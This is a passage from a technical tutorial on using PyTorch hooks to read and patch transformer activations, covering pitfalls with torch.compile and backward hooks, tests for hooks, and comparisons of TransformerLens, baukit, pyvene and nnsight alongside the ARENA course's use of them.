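    torch.allclose(hs[12], last)                            # False
    torch.allclose(hs[12], model.transformer.ln_f(last))    # True
```

A mismatch can also come from a hook on the wrong module. In the Hugging Face forum question *GPT2*, a user found that `hidden_states[20]` in GPT-2 medium differed from the value a hook recorded. `hidden_states[20]` is the output of the twentieth block, `transformer.h.19`, but the user had put the hook on `transformer.h.19.mlp.dropout`, which outputs only what the MLP adds to the residual stream. A hook on `transformer.h.19` would have recorded the whole stream.

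The library's capture hooks and the user's patch run in the order they were registered. If the capture hook was registered first, the list contains the patched block's original output, but the entries for later blocks include the patch's effects. If the patch was registered first, the list contains the patched value. Registering the patch with `prepend=True` makes it run first in either case.

Built-in capture can also miss modules, because Transformers chooses which modules to record by class, and a custom class needs to be on its list. According to Hugging Face's *model output tracing*, `from_pretrained` updates the list for replacements that the user has registered with the library. A user who builds the model directly from a configuration must call `patch_output_recorders(model)`, or the capture hooks never run on the new modules.

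### Changing hooks after `torch.compile`

`torch.compile` speeds up a model by tracing its operations and turning them into faster code. Early versions ignored module hooks. The current version traces the contents of `__call__`, including any forward hooks and pre-hooks. *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023) describes hooks as supported by default if the user installs them before compiling and doesn't change them afterwards.

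`torch.compile(model)` returns a wrapper immediately, but tracing and compilation don't start until the first forward call. AWS Neuron's *Tensor Capture Design*, which describes a debugging tool for Amazon's AI chips, relies on this delay to make hooks registered before the first call part of the compiled model.

After the first call to a model compiled with `torch.compile`, a new hook may have no effect, and a removed hook may keep running. PyTorch normally protects compiled code with guards, which check at each call that the assumptions made during compilation still hold. If a guard fails, PyTorch recompiles. But `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` is `True` by default, so PyTorch doesn't check whether the hooks have changed. A prompt of a new length can still cause a recompilation, which picks up the hooks present at that moment, so the same hook could work on some prompts and not on others.

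PyTorch's developers chose this default because most users have no hooks and would pay for the checks at every call. In PyTorch's *Skip nnmodule hook guards by default*, the change that introduced it, they acknowledged that it leaves "silent correctness issues" when users modify or remove hooks later. Users can turn the checks on before compiling:

```python
torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards = False
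```

Every call then takes longer, and every change to the hooks can trigger a new compilation. A sweep over 120 patches, each with its own hook, could spend more time compiling than running the model. For patching, it is usually simpler to call the original `model`, which `torch.compile(model)` leaves uncompiled.

In a compiled model, a hook on certain common modules, such as convolutions, also makes PyTorch run that module outside the compiled code, which Constable warns can slow some models considerably. Backward hooks inside one compiled section run together after the backward pass of the whole section, so you can't infer the order of the layers from when the hooks run. PyTorch also skips the error handling behind `always_call` while compiling, so a cleanup hook may not run if `forward` fails.

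### In-place edits with backward hooks

Adding a full backward hook can make a working model raise an error about a view being modified in place. The hook adds operations that catch the gradients, and these operations pass views of the original tensors to the module and the code after it. PyTorch does not allow in-place edits to these views, so an `nn.ReLU(inplace=True)` directly after the hooked module is enough to cause the error.

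Changing the ReLU to `inplace=False` fixes that case. If the in-place edit is in a forward hook, cloning the tensor before editing it or writing `h = h + v` instead of `h += v` fixes it. The error appears only when PyTorch is tracking gradients, so it won't show up in a test run inside `torch.no_grad()`.

### Testing a hook

A short set of tests catches most of these mistakes. The tests below use four prompts of ten random tokens. The batch, sequence and hidden dimensions all have different sizes, so mixing them up changes the shape.

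```python
batch = {"input_ids": torch.randint(0, 50257, (4, 10))}
block = model.transformer.h[8]
seen = []

def save(h):
    assert isinstance(h, torch.Tensor)
    assert h.shape == (4, 10, 768)
    seen.append(h.clone())
    return h

with torch.no_grad():
    base = model(**batch).logits

# the hook runs once and receives the right kind of value
run_with_edit(batch, block, save)
assert len(seen) == 1

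# patching a run with its own activations changes nothing
same = run_with_edit(batch, block, lambda h: seen[0])
assert torch.allclose(same, base, atol=1e-3)

# a large edit changes the output for every prompt
noise = 100 * torch.randn(768)
changed = run_with_edit(batch, block, lambda h: h + noise)
assert ((changed - base).abs().amax(dim=(1, 2)) > 0.01).all()

# nothing is left behind
with torch.no_grad():
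    again = model(**batch).logits
assert torch.allclose(again, base, atol=1e-3)
```

A call count of zero means something bypassed the hook or compiled code skipped it. A count of two often means an earlier copy of the hook is still registered. Higher counts can also be correct. ALBERT, for example, uses the same block for all its layers, so a hook on that block runs once per layer. During generation, the expected count is the number of forward passes.

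Patching a run with its own activations catches a cache entry from the wrong layer and a saved tensor that later code has overwritten. It also catches a model left in training mode, where dropout randomly zeroes some activations and makes every run different. But a hook that never runs passes this test, and so does one that uses `output[0]` on a plain tensor, because that hook copies the first prompt's values back onto the first prompt. The shape check and the large edit catch the `output[0]` mistake. nnterp, the library in the Paper Notes summary, checks the shapes from its hooks whenever a user loads a model.

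A large edit used to test a hook should be one that normalization won't remove. Adding the same constant to all 768 numbers in an activation vector leaves GPT-2's logits almost unchanged, because each normalization subtracts the vector's mean. Multiplying the last block's output by 1,000 also does almost nothing, because the final normalization rescales it. Adding random noise avoids both problems. Each prompt's logits need a separate check, because a comparison across the whole batch would show a change even if the edit reached only the first prompt.

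## How interpretability libraries build on hooks, and how ARENA teaches them

Hooks give access to a module's inputs and outputs, but not to the values it computes in between. Interpretability libraries deal with this limit in different ways, and they save users from writing their own code to register and remove hooks.

### Values inside `forward`

The MLP in Meta's Llama models computes its output in one line:

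```python
down_proj(act_fn(gate_proj(x)) * up_proj(x))
```

The multiplication, unlike the four named parts, is not a module, so it can't have its own hook. ROME, a method that changes a fact in a language model by editing the weights of one MLP, needs the result of that multiplication. Evan Lloyd ran into this problem when trying to reproduce ROME on Llama, and explains it in the discussion under *graphpatch*, the announcement of a patching library. A pre-hook on `down_proj` can read the product because `down_proj`, the next step, happens to be a module. If that step were a plain matrix multiplication, no hook could reach the product.

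Replacing such a value can be harder than reading it. If several later steps use the value, each step must be a module with its own pre-hook. In Llama, only `down_proj` uses the product, so one pre-hook is enough. In an example from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), a pre-hook in Llama 3.1 8B sets three entries of the layer 16 product to 10 at the last token of the prompt "The truth is the". This can make the model produce "lie" rather than "truth".

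Lloyd's solution compiles the model into a graph of its individual operations, so users can patch any of them by name. In the announcement's example, zeroing the logit for "Paris" makes Llama continue "The Eiffel Tower, located in" with "the heart of the French capital".

A hook also can't read attention weights if the model never stores them. The Transformers library usually computes attention with a fused kernel, a single GPU program that performs several steps without storing the results in between, so the full table of attention weights never exists as a tensor. Loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` makes it compute the weights as a separate step, which takes more time and memory. This also changes the model's outputs slightly. According to TransformerLens' source code, they differ from the outputs with PyTorch's default attention function, `sdpa`, by about 0.001 in 32-bit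 precision, because the operations run in a different order.

### TransformerLens

TransformerLens gets around the module boundary with HookPoints, modules that return their input unchanged. Whoever writes the model passes a value through a HookPoint, and an ordinary forward hook on the HookPoint can then read or replace it. Llama's MLP would need one extra module, here called `hook_product`:

```python
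def forward(self, x):
    product = self.act_fn(self.gate_proj(x)) * self.up_proj(x)
    product = self.hook_product(product)
    return self.down_proj(product)
```

If a hook replaces `product`, every later step that uses `product` gets the new value, whether or not that step is a module. HookPoints can also expose the residual stream between attention and the MLP, which no module in the usual GPT-2 code outputs.

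The library's older model class, `HookedTransformer`, is a separate implementation of the transformer with HookPoints throughout. Its hook names are the same for every architecture, so code written for GPT-2 often works on Llama once you change the model name. But the developers have to implement each new architecture and convert its weights, and their version may differ subtly from the original. Lloyd criticized HookPoints as hard to maintain for this reason.

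`HookedTransformer` also simplifies the weights when it loads a model. It folds each normalization's learned scaling into the next layer and centres some of the weights around zero. The model's probabilities and the logit difference between two tokens stay the same, but individual logits and many activations change. A steering vector computed from the Hugging Face model may therefore not work at the same point in `HookedTransformer`.

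The newer class, `TransformerBridge`, wraps the Hugging Face model instead of replacing it. It keeps the original weights by default and switches attention to the eager version so that hooks can record attention scores and patterns. Its hook names are different:

| Activation | `HookedTransformer` | `TransformerBridge` |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | `hook_embed` | `embed.hook_out` |
| Queries in block 5 | `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` | `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out` |
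| Residual stream after block 5 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.5.hook_out` |

Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` on a bridge makes the old names work too. It also changes the model's activations to match those of `HookedTransformer`, so users shouldn't mix caches saved before and after the call.

Both classes have a method `run_with_cache`, which returns the output and an activation cache. It saves the value at every HookPoint unless a `names_filter` restricts it to some of them. `run_with_hooks` takes a list of pairs, each with a hook name and a function. The function receives the activation and the HookPoint, whose `name` identifies where it was called, so one function can handle many HookPoints. These two methods do the same things as the hand-written `run_and_cache` and `run_with_edit`.

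They also remove their hooks at the end of the run, so a broken hook doesn't stay on the model after the user adds a corrected one. TransformerLens' reference page *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* recommends the two methods for this reason. Hooks added with `add_hook` stay until the user calls `reset_hooks()`, which removes those marked `is_permanent=True` only if the user passes `including_permanent=True`.

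By default, `run_with_hooks` removes its hooks after the forward pass, so a backward hook would be gone before the user calls `loss.backward()`. The documented fix is to pass `reset_hooks_end=False` and remove the hooks later. The user can also run both passes inside a `with model.hooks(...)` block, which removes the hooks when the block ends.

TransformerLens also adds a beginning-of-text token to prompts by default, even for models trained without one. The ten-token prompt about John and Mary then has eleven tokens, so a patch at position 9 changes the activation at "milk" instead of the one at the final token, "to". Passing `prepend_bos=False` restores the original numbering.

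### baukit and pyvene

baukit, which David Bau released in 2022, stays much closer to plain PyTorch. Its main tool, `Trace`, registers a forward hook on one module at the start of a `with` block and removes it at the end. With the Hugging Face GPT-2 from the earlier examples:

```python
from baukit import Trace

with Trace(model, "transformer.h.5", clone=True,
           detach=True, stop=True) as t:
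    model(**clean)

t.output    # what block 5 returned
```

By default, `Trace` stores the output tensor itself, still attached to the gradient graph. A user who wants a detached copy must set the `clone` and `detach` options. At least one copy of the code ignores both options when a module returns a tuple, because the function that copies the tuple doesn't apply them to the tensors inside.

The option `stop=True` saves computation by ending the forward pass early. Once block 5 has run, the hook raises a `StopForward` exception, which the `with` statement catches. Blocks 6 to 11 don't run, and the model returns no logits. Any lines after the model call inside the `with` block don't run either.

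To change an activation, the user passes a function as `edit_output`, and `Trace` saves the edited output rather than the original. `TraceDict` does the same for a list of modules. It gives the editing function each module's name along with its output, so the function can treat layers differently. With `stop=True`, `TraceDict` stops the forward pass after the last module in the list, even if other listed modules haven't run yet. If the user lists block 8 and then block 3, it records only block 3.

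pyvene, a library from Stanford, replaces the hook function with a description of the intervention. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, describe a configuration format in which users specify interventions on a model's modules. pyvene then attaches hooks that collect or overwrite the activations there. Two of its developers, Geiger and Potts, had introduced interchange interventions in 2020.

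An intervention in pyvene can have its own parameters, which the user trains while the model's weights stay fixed. For example, a researcher may suspect that a model stores the gender of a name in a few directions of the residual stream, but not know which ones. A trainable intervention can search for directions along which swapping activations between two prompts changes the answer as expected. With plain hooks, the researcher would have to write the training code by hand. Users can also share the model together with its interventions, which is harder when an experiment's hook functions are scattered through a notebook.

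### nnsight

nnsight works with any PyTorch model. Users write reads and edits as ordinary statements inside a `with` block, and the library connects them to the forward pass. Its developers have changed how this works since Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented the first design at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

In that design, nnsight recorded the statements as an intervention graph, a list of operations with links to the model's own computation, rather than letting Python carry them out one by one. Links called getters carried activations from the model into the user's operations, and links called setters carried the results back. The combined graph could not contain a loop. For example, a user could not compute a new output for block 2 from the output of block 5 in the same pass, because block 5 depends on block 2.

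Researchers could save the graph as text and run it on another computer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built a service for this, NDIF, which keeps large open models loaded and runs experiments that researchers send to it. Several users can share one copy of a model because the graph contains only known operations. Fiotto-Kaufman's group contrasts NDIF with Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic that runs arbitrary code and therefore needs a separate copy of the model for each user.

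The drawback was that tensors had no actual values while nnsight recorded the user's statements. nnsight could check tensor shapes in advance, but other mistakes appeared only when the graph ran. *vLLM Lens*, a paper on a competing tool, reports that the tool's developers found this approach hard to debug.

The current design runs the user's code directly. According to NNsight's guide for AI coding agents, the library takes the code out of the `with` block and runs it in a worker thread, separate from the model's thread. Suppose the code zeroes the output of block 0 and then saves the output of block 6. The worker requests block 0's output and waits. When block 0 finishes, a hook passes the tensor to the worker and the model pauses. The worker zeroes the tensor, requests block 6's output and waits again, and the model continues with block 1. Only one of the two threads runs at a time. Because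 the worker has real tensors, `print` and `if` work as usual.

This design is also the reason for nnsight's strictest rule, that users must request values in the order in which the model computes them. With `traced` as an nnsight model, the following code breaks it:

```python
with traced.trace(prompt):
    late = traced.transformer.h[5].output.save()
    early = traced.transformer.h[2].output.save()   # too late
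```

The worker waits at the first line until block 5 has finished. By then, block 2 has already run and will not run again in this pass, so trying to read its output causes an error or makes the program hang. With the intervention graph, two independent reads did not have to follow the order in which the blocks run, because nnsight had all the requests before the model started.

Swapping the two lines fixes the example. If that is inconvenient, the user can put the second request in a separate `invoke` block without a prompt, which runs on the same batch in its own worker thread. Requests for gradients go in the opposite order, because the backward pass reaches the last layers first.

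The same waiting can cause code to be skipped during generation. A loop over `tracer.iter[:]` has no fixed end, so after the last token the worker keeps waiting for another step. nnsight then gives a warning and skips everything after the loop. With a fixed range such as `tracer.iter[:5]`, the loop ends and the remaining code runs.

nnsight's `.source` property gives users access to values inside a module. It rewrites the module's `forward` method so that they can read or replace values at the function calls inside it, as they can with a module's output. Printing `module.source` shows the code and the available places. Users don't need to change the model's files, but their code then depends on how `forward` is written, and a new version of Transformers can break it. `.source` also can't reach values inside a fused attention kernel, because Python runs the kernel as a single call.

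### One edit in two libraries

The two programs below both zero the output of GPT-2's first block. The first uses TransformerLens:

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

prompt = "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2", device="cpu")

def zero(activation, hook):
    return torch.zeros_like(activation)

logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(
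    prompt, prepend_bos=False,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.0.hook_out", zero)],
)
```

The second follows the example in nnsight's description of version 0.8.4:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

traced = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with traced.trace(prompt):
    traced.transformer.h[0].output[:] = 0
    logits = traced.output.logits.save()
```

In nnsight, `.save()` keeps a value after the block ends, and `dispatch=True` loads the weights immediately.

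Users can check whether this edit worked. GPT-2 adds token and position information before block 0, so zeroing that block's output erases all of it. The logits should then be the same at every position and for every prompt, up to rounding. If they still vary with the prompt, the edit did not reach the whole tensor.

### Speed and choice of library

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also timed how long each of the four libraries took to load a model and to run activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts, on a machine with four Nvidia H100 GPUs. The prompts came from a dataset of sentences like the one about John and Mary. The table gives both times in seconds, with loading first.

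| Library | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.15 / 0.073 | 6.11 / 0.220 | 4.53 / 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.14 / 0.074 | 6.26 / 0.222 | 5.74 / 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 8.99 / 0.205 | 21.56 / 0.208 | 20.63 / 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.53 / 0.073 | 6.35 / 0.227 | 5.99 / 0.335 |

TransformerLens took about three times as long to load each model, probably because it converts the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the patching times as comparable for all three models, but TransformerLens took nearly three times as long to patch GPT-2 XL. The differences were small on the two larger models. These 2025 results are for nnsight's graph design and TransformerLens with converted weights, so they may not hold for worker threads or `TransformerBridge`.

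In a separate test, running experiments remotely on NDIF was faster than loading and running the model locally for models of 3 billion parameters or more. NDIF adds a roughly constant communication delay, while the time to load a model grows with its size.

For most experiments on small models, features matter more than these differences in speed.

| Library | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Names for values inside attention and the MLP, automatic removal of hooks, ready-made analysis tools | Covers only transformer language models, and each architecture needs support from the developers |
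| baukit | Little to learn beyond PyTorch hooks, works on any module, can stop a run early | Only module inputs and outputs, and the user handles tuples and copying |
| pyvene | Interventions that users can train and share | A configuration format to learn, and more code between the user and the hook |
| nnsight | Any PyTorch model, access inside `forward`, remote runs on large models | Requests must follow the model's order, and module names differ between architectures |

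Module names differ between architectures. The blocks are at `transformer.h` in GPT-2 but at `model.layers` in Llama, so an nnsight or baukit experiment needs new paths for each model family. A researcher comparing many architectures may prefer TransformerLens for its uniform names. For a single new model that TransformerLens doesn't support, nnsight or plain hooks are quicker.

### Hooks in the ARENA course

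ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week course in machine learning for AI safety. Its exercises are free online. The organizers scheduled the ninth run for 5 October to 6 November 2026, according to the *ARENA 9.0 call for applicants*. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026), a learner's account from August, lists five chapters. The transformer interpretability chapter is the largest, with 12 sets of exercises.

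Students first build a transformer from scratch, then take the set "Intro to Mech Interp" (mechanistic interpretability), which also introduces TransformerLens. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an unofficial companion to the set, lists hooks among the tools students use, along with activations, weights and attention patterns. Students study induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token after it will come next. Kaieda also describes analysing which positions a head attends to, what it copies from them, and how strongly heads in different layers feed into each other.

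nnsight comes in with the set on function vectors, vectors that make a model perform a task such as giving antonyms when a researcher adds them to its activations. As *How ARENA course material gets made* explains, introducing the library was a secondary goal of these exercises. Callum McDougall, who created ARENA, wrote its nnsight tutorial, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank him for it in their paper.

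In two newer exercise sets, students write more of the hook code themselves. *New ARENA material*, an announcement from early 2026, describes exercises on attribution graphs, which show how strongly a model's internal features influence one another and the output. Students write functions that add hooks and run backward passes to compute the gradient between each pair of features. They then write code to remove weak connections, and only afterwards use a library that does all of this.

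The other set is about activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In an extended exercise, students start from a base model and a small set of additional weights and write the function that runs the oracle, assembling the prompts and the forward pass with its hooks. The same announcement mentions a set on models that become broadly misaligned after narrow training, in which a steering experiment fails and students have to look inside the model to work out why.

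It is less clear whether the course teaches PyTorch's own `register_forward_hook`, because the announcement doesn't specify which kind of hook students write for attribution graphs or activation oracles. According to Kaieda, the course's GitHub page lists only the first two interpretability sets as compulsory, though that page may be out of date. A student who stops there will have used hooks mainly through TransformerLens, where the hook function receives a plain tensor and the library removes the hook afterwards. To work directly on a Hugging Face model, that student would have to learn about tuples and handles separately. Kaieda's own difficulties were more basic and came mostly from losing track of tensor shapes.
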